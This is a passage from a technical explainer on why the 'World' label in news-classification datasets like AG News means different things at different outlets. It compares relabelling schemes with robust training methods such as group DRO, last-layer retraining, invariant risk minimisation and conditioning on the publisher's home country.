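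Some of the new categories also have unclear boundaries. Agreement was above 0.90 for sport and weather but averaged only 0.43 for "economy, business and finance". The student often classified stories about sales of technology products as science and technology, and stories about electricity infrastructure as environment. It also confused "human interest", which covers celebrities' lives, with arts and entertainment. Replacing "World" with topics therefore removes a label whose meaning depends on the source but introduces several vague ones. This is usually worthwhile for a developer combining articles from several publishers, because annotators in different countries can work from the same category descriptions, and more examples can clarify those descriptions.

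Topic labels leave out information that some users want. A reader can't find foreign news using only the label "politics", and a newspaper can't fill its World page using topics alone.

### Recording the place separately

The missing information can go in a second field. IPTC's standards already separate a story's subject from its location. Its guidelines use Media Topics for subjects, a vocabulary called World Region for parts of the world, and the international standard codes for countries. IPTC's *ninjs is News in JSON*, which describes its news format, also lists places and subjects as separate kinds of information about a story.

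Under the guidelines for maintaining Media Topics, labels also "should not be too country specific" and should work for users in different countries and cultures. "World" names no country, but its meaning as foreign news depends on which country counts as home.

Separate fields for topic and country avoid a long list of combined labels. Combining 17 topics with 200 countries would require 3,400 categories, most with few examples. IPTC faced this problem with sports, where every combination of event, distance, age group and gender would have needed its own term. Since 2017, it has recorded such details as "facets" attached to a more general term, so the women's 200-metre breaststroke doesn't need a separate entry.

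With separate fields for topic and country, a developer can find all the political stories about India, whoever published them, and measure whether the topic classifier does worse on stories about some countries than others. The classifier can still use place names as shortcuts, but the separate fields make the resulting errors easier to find.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a story's place. The talks in Hungary involve two countries, and a report on climate science may have no particular location. One rule would be to record every country where the main event happens or whose government takes part, and to leave the field empty when there is none. Software can fill in many places, but the study of local American newspapers found that it misses some, so someone should check a sample.

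A publisher can keep its own sections and link them to the standard topics. IPTC provides different kinds of link for terms that have the same meaning, a close meaning or a broader meaning, or are only related. A Politics section that contains only domestic politics could have the standard topic politics as its broader term. "World" would need looser links to several topics. Anyone who later merged the data could then see from the kind of link that sections with the same name may not be equivalent.

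According to the guidelines, IPTC updates Media Topics every two or three months without changing a term's meaning or reusing its identifier, and it marks old terms as retired instead of deleting them. A developer should still record which version the annotators used.

### Allowing several labels

Some stories fit both "World" and a topic, and choosing only one discards information. If annotators may choose more than one label, as they could for YNAT, the American outlet's report on Kerala can be labeled both "World" and "Politics".

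The classifier then makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. The usual loss for one story adds up the errors:

$$L = -\sum_k \bigl[y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\bigr]$$

Here y_k is 1 if the story has label k and 0 if it does not, and p_k is the model's probability for that label. This loss works only if annotators record every label that applies. Suppose a developer switches to it but keeps the old data, in which the American report has only the label World. The missing Politics label is then treated as y_k = 0. A probability of 90% for Politics would be reasonable, but it adds 2.30 to the loss, and training will push it down.

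*NatCat* trains its models on similar yes-or-no decisions. For each text and one of its correct categories, it draws seven other categories at random to serve as wrong answers. Wikipedia has so many categories that a random one will seldom fit the text. If there were only a dozen news sections to draw from, Politics would often be used as a wrong answer for a World story about an election, even though it also fits.

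Someone therefore has to review the single-label stories and add the missing labels, which takes almost as much work as assigning topics from scratch. This option preserves more of the editors' decisions and suits a website that shows the same story in two places. But it does not settle what "World" means, since only the American outlet's copy of the Kerala report should have that label.

### Keeping the section and storing the home country

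Adding each publisher's home country to its stories takes much less work, because a developer needs to look it up only once per publisher. The developer keeps every story and changes no labels. In the two-outlet example, a classifier could then label every story correctly by checking whether the story's country matches the publisher's home country.

The classifier might not learn that general rule, however. With only two countries in the data, it could memorise the four combinations of place and home country and then fail on articles from a London newspaper. Training on publishers from more countries would help. Adding a field that states whether the story takes place at home or abroad would also help, but filling it in requires knowing where the story takes place.

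Knowing a publisher's home country also doesn't resolve differences between publishers' section lists, such as DER Standard's lack of a politics section. To use home countries with AG News, the developer would first have to recover the publishers' names from the original corpus.

If the topic, the places and the home country are all available, a program can assign the section without any "World" labels in the training data. Let F be the topics that a newspaper moves to its World pages when the events happen abroad, and let h be its home country:

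$$\text{section} = \begin{cases} \text{World} & \text{if the topic is in } F \text{ and } h \text{ is not among the places} \\ \text{the usual section for the topic} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the British newspaper, F might contain politics, conflict, disasters and crime, but not business. The rule would then put the Kerala election under World and Tesco's sales in Hungary under Business. The editor chose World for the minister's talks, but the rule would put them under Politics because Britain is one of the places involved. A newspaper could correct such cases by hand or refine the rule.

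An app with readers in several countries could use the same rule, with the reader's country as h. The conversion can't be reversed, because you can't tell from the label "World" alone whether a story was about an election or a flood. A developer collecting new data should therefore store the topic, the places and the publisher, even if the first product needs only sections.

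## Can a different training method solve the problem without new labels?

Relabeling a large dataset takes work, so a developer may prefer to keep the labels and train the model differently. Researchers have proposed many training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts, but these methods need a feature of the text that predicts the label in the same way at every outlet, which the model can use instead. The label "Sports" has such features, but "World" may not if the outlets have different home countries.

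### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while failing on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here g is a group and n_g is the number of examples in it. The developer chooses the groups, which could be outlets or combinations of place and label, such as stories about India labeled Politics.

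Each group has a weight. At every step, the training program computes each group's average loss L, multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηL), and rescales the weights so they add up to one. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss. Groups with a high loss therefore gain weight, and they gain it faster when η is larger.

This procedure can fail when a large network memorises its training data. The training loss then approaches zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve, but the model still fails on new examples from the small groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) addressed this by stopping training early or penalising large weights more heavily than usual. This raised worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, by 10 to 40 percentage points on a sentence-pair task and two image tasks.

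*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists results for two text collections, MNLI and CivilComments, taken from a 2023 benchmark. MNLI is the collection of sentence pairs. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, and its groups combine that label with the demographic groups a comment mentions.

| Collection | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
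|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| MNLI | Group DRO | 81.1% | 76.0% |

Simply resampling the training data did better than group DRO on CivilComments (73.3% for the worst group) but worse on MNLI (72.3%).

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting takes less compute because it retrains only the network's last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method, based on the finding that ordinary networks learn several relevant features, such as the object in a picture and its background. The last layer may give too much weight to the wrong ones.

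The developer first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer. The next step is to assemble a smaller dataset D̂ with the same number of examples from each group and fit a new last layer w to it:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in \hat D} -\log p_w(y \mid \phi(x))$$

Here φ(x) is the frozen network's representation of the text. In the unequal pool of US and Indian stories, the smallest combination of place and label is the 60 US stories labeled World, so the balanced set would contain 240 stories.

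Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to CivilComments, defining the groups by patterns that UNMASK had found automatically. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labeled groups.

On MNLI, however, the same method lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct for sentence patterns spread across three labels. The frozen representation may also lack the necessary information. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy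 on several standard benchmarks.

### Seeking a rule that holds at every source

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the differences between sources to find out which features to trust. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is the best choice for every source. Enforcing this exactly is hard, so their practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

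$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\bigr\|^2$$

R^e is the average loss at source e, and Φ is the model. The number w multiplies the model's outputs, making its predictions more or less confident. The penalty for a source is positive if changing w from 1 could lower that source's loss. The model is therefore penalized for using a feature that warrants more confidence at one source than at another, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

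Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on telling low handwritten digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A model trained the ordinary way learned the colours and scored 17.1% on the test data, while one trained with IRM scored 66.9%.

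Later results were less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the right rule even on very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training on new sources. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the invariant one on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinary model on unfamiliar sources. If a cue's link to the label reverses there, the predictor does much worse than chance. On Amazon reviews, IRM predicted 70.3% of star ratings correctly, compared with 72.0% for ordinary training, according to leaderboard results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce.

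### Learning to generate the text

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p_\theta(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

For text, Li and colleagues put a marker for the correct category at the start of each training example and trained a small language model to predict every following token. To classify a new text, they ran the model on it once with each category's marker and chose the category whose marker made the text most probable. The developer doesn't need to define groups or know what the shortcut is.

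On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary classifier, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues trained these models from scratch, without the earlier language training that BERT receives, so the scores are not comparable with those for deep feature reweighting. They also trained the same network as an ordinary classifier, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%, so the network's design does not explain the gain.

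Generative classifiers have to model the whole text, but they can still give some features more weight than others. In experiments with synthetic data, Li and colleagues found that simple generative classifiers gave more weight to whichever features agreed with the label most consistently. These classifiers gave little weight to the shortcut when the genuine feature was reliable, but they did worse than ordinary logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data when the researchers made that feature much noisier.

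### Why "World" breaks the assumption

Zhu and colleagues call the shared assumption a "universal Bayes classifier", meaning that a single function of the input gives the best possible answer for every source. Arjovsky and colleagues build a similar condition into IRM, which allows inputs and label noise to differ between sources but requires the expected label given its causes to stay the same. They argue that this is realistic for human annotation if the annotation process is "close to deterministic and shared across environments". In the two-outlet example, the filing rules are deterministic, but the outlets don't share them.

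Suppose the text shows only where a story happened. Let p be the chance that the classifier answers World for a story about India, and q the chance that it does so for a story about the United States. Each outlet devotes 70% of its stories to its own country, so the accuracies are:

$$A_{\text{American}} = 0.7(1-q) + 0.3p$$

$$A_{\text{Indian}} = 0.7(1-p) + 0.3q$$

$$A_{\text{American}} + A_{\text{Indian}} = 1.4 - 0.4(p+q)$$

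The sum is at most 1.4, so the lower of the two accuracies is at most 70%. The classifier can reach 70% on both outlets only if p and q are both zero. It then no longer relies on place names, but it answers Politics every time.

Group DRO minimises loss rather than error, but it leads to the same answer. Ordinary training on the unequal pool produces a loss of 0.21 on the American outlet and 1.40 on the Indian one. With the outlets as groups, group DRO shifts weight to the Indian outlet until both losses are 0.61. The classifier then gives every story a 30% probability of World, as it would after ordinary training on the equal pool. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst source's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the sources' losses.

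Accuracy on the worst outlet would rise from 0% to 70%, but recall for World would fall from 80% to zero. A developer who looked only at the worst outlet might consider the method a success.

The table gives the results for the other methods, still on the unequal pool. All rows except the last are based on the assumption that the model can't recognise the outlet.

| Training | Rule the classifier learns | American outlet | Indian outlet |
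|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | India means World, US means Politics | 100% | 0% |
| Group DRO, with outlets as groups | Always Politics | 70% | 70% |
| Deep feature reweighting, balanced by place and label | Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Always Politics | 70% | 70% |
| Generative classifier | India means World, US means Politics | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with the home country as input | Foreign means World, home means Politics | 100% | 100% |

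Deep feature reweighting does no better than guessing because half the balanced stories about each country are labeled World. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has to discard the place a story is about, since the best way to use it differs between the outlets. That leaves a predictor that uses no features, which Arjovsky and colleagues describe as invariant but weak.

The generative classifier learns that 80% of World stories and 20% of Politics stories are about India. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies these figures by the categories' prior probabilities, which gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for World and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for Politics. It therefore assigns a story about India a 63% probability of being World, the same as a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

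If the text reveals its outlet, group DRO can do better than 70%, but only by learning source cues, which don't help with text from a new outlet. To lower the loss on the Indian outlet without raising it on the American one, the model has to recognise the outlet.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with sentiment ratings, in which people disagreed about the same sentences, shows the same failure on real data. Group DRO and IRM both used the raters' identities during training, but Group DRO was right 49.1% of the time, no better than ordinary training on the sentences alone, and IRM was right 48.1% of the time. CORAL, which makes the representations from different sources statistically similar, reached 48.4%. Only models that also received information about the rater when making predictions did better.

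### Telling the model the home country

Zhu and colleagues' most successful method uses ordinary training with an extra input:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \ell\bigl(y_{sj},\, f(x_{sj}, m_s)\bigr)$$

N is the number of sources, n_s is the number of examples from source s, ℓ is the loss, and m_s is a description of the source. In the sentiment experiment, the researchers wrote m_s as a short text profile of the rater beside each sentence. For news, the developer could add a line such as "Home country: India" to each article. This requires data on every publisher's home country, but no new labels.

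Zhu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which trains a separate output layer for each source and uses the profile to weight the layers. It reached 54.2%, against 90.5% for the simpler method. They suggest that it works poorly with many sources that have few examples each, which would also be the case for a collection of small newspapers.

To check whether a trained model uses the home country, the developer can replace "India" with "United States" in the added line and leave the article unchanged. For the Kerala election report, the prediction should change from Politics to World.

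The article still has the same subject, so that change also shows that the classifier has learned filing decisions rather than topics.

An outlet's home country is only a partial description of its rule, because outlets also have different lists of sections. Zhu and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost by using a partial description is at most the share of cases in which the best rule based on that description disagrees with the source's own best rule. Using the outlet's name instead would remove this loss for outlets seen in training, but the model would have learned nothing about a new outlet's name.

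If an outlet's home country is unknown, the classifier could use other articles from that outlet instead. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with Amazon reviews, and accuracy for reviewers at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. It is probably easier to infer a newspaper's home country from its headlines than a person's standards from their other reviews.

The extra input is less useful for labels that mean the same everywhere. One test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with a dog labeled "dog" in every style. Naming the style raised one small model's accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%, but a large model scored 98.6% with or without the style name. With news topics, the extra input could become a new shortcut if one country's outlets supplied most of the business stories.

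### When different training does help

The four methods suit labels that refer to the same topic everywhere, with place as only an extra cue. Suppose a developer has replaced "World" with topic labels, and the data contains 450 disaster stories and 50 political stories from Brazil, with the numbers reversed for Britain. The rule "Brazil means disaster, Britain means politics" is right 90% of the time but always wrong on Brazilian politics and British disasters. Words such as "flood" and "parliament" can identify the topic in all four groups. The model can therefore improve on Brazilian politics without getting worse on Brazilian disasters, which wouldn't be possible if the labels conflicted.

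Deep feature reweighting is sensible to try first on such data, because fitting a new last layer takes little computation and the developer can keep the old one if nothing improves. It is most promising when the original model already distinguishes the topics but gives too much weight to places. The balanced set used to fit the new layer needs enough examples of unusual combinations, such as political stories from Brazil.

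Group DRO also needs those examples, both for training and for choosing settings such as when to stop. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it and other methods on images with little data and very strong shortcuts. The validation sets had too few examples from the small groups to choose settings reliably. Many of the methods also depended on group labels, and a tool for finding the groups automatically worked poorly when the small groups were tiny. Developers of news classifiers often know each article's outlet, but they would usually have to extract the place from the article.

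The problem is worse when a group is missing entirely. The 2025 worst-group comparison removed one combination of colour and label from a set of coloured digits. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 9.7% for ordinary training and 59.6% for the paper's own method, which also penalises reliance on differences between sources within a class. Reweighting can't supply examples of Brazilian politics if the training data has none.

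Training on a less biased subset of the data isn't a dependable substitute for new labels. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of selecting small training sets from ten datasets with known shortcuts. Some selections weakened the link between shortcut and label, but the models trained on them were not reliably more robust.

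IRM is worth testing against well-tuned ordinary training when the data comes from several sources that share a labeling rule but differ in how strongly place predicts the label. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which no method beat that baseline by more than one percentage point.

A generative classifier makes more sense when the developer suspects a shortcut but can't name it, and cares more about accuracy on the worst group than average accuracy. It is slower to use because the model must process each text once per category, which means four times for AG News and 42 times for HuffPost's sections.

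The method that worked most consistently in Delzer and Bender's study adds altered copies of the training images to break the link between the shortcut and the label. The developer of a news classifier could copy the report on Tesco's sales in Hungary, replace Hungary with other countries, and keep the label Business. But if the developer did this with an election report labeled World, the label would be wrong whenever the new country was the publisher's own.
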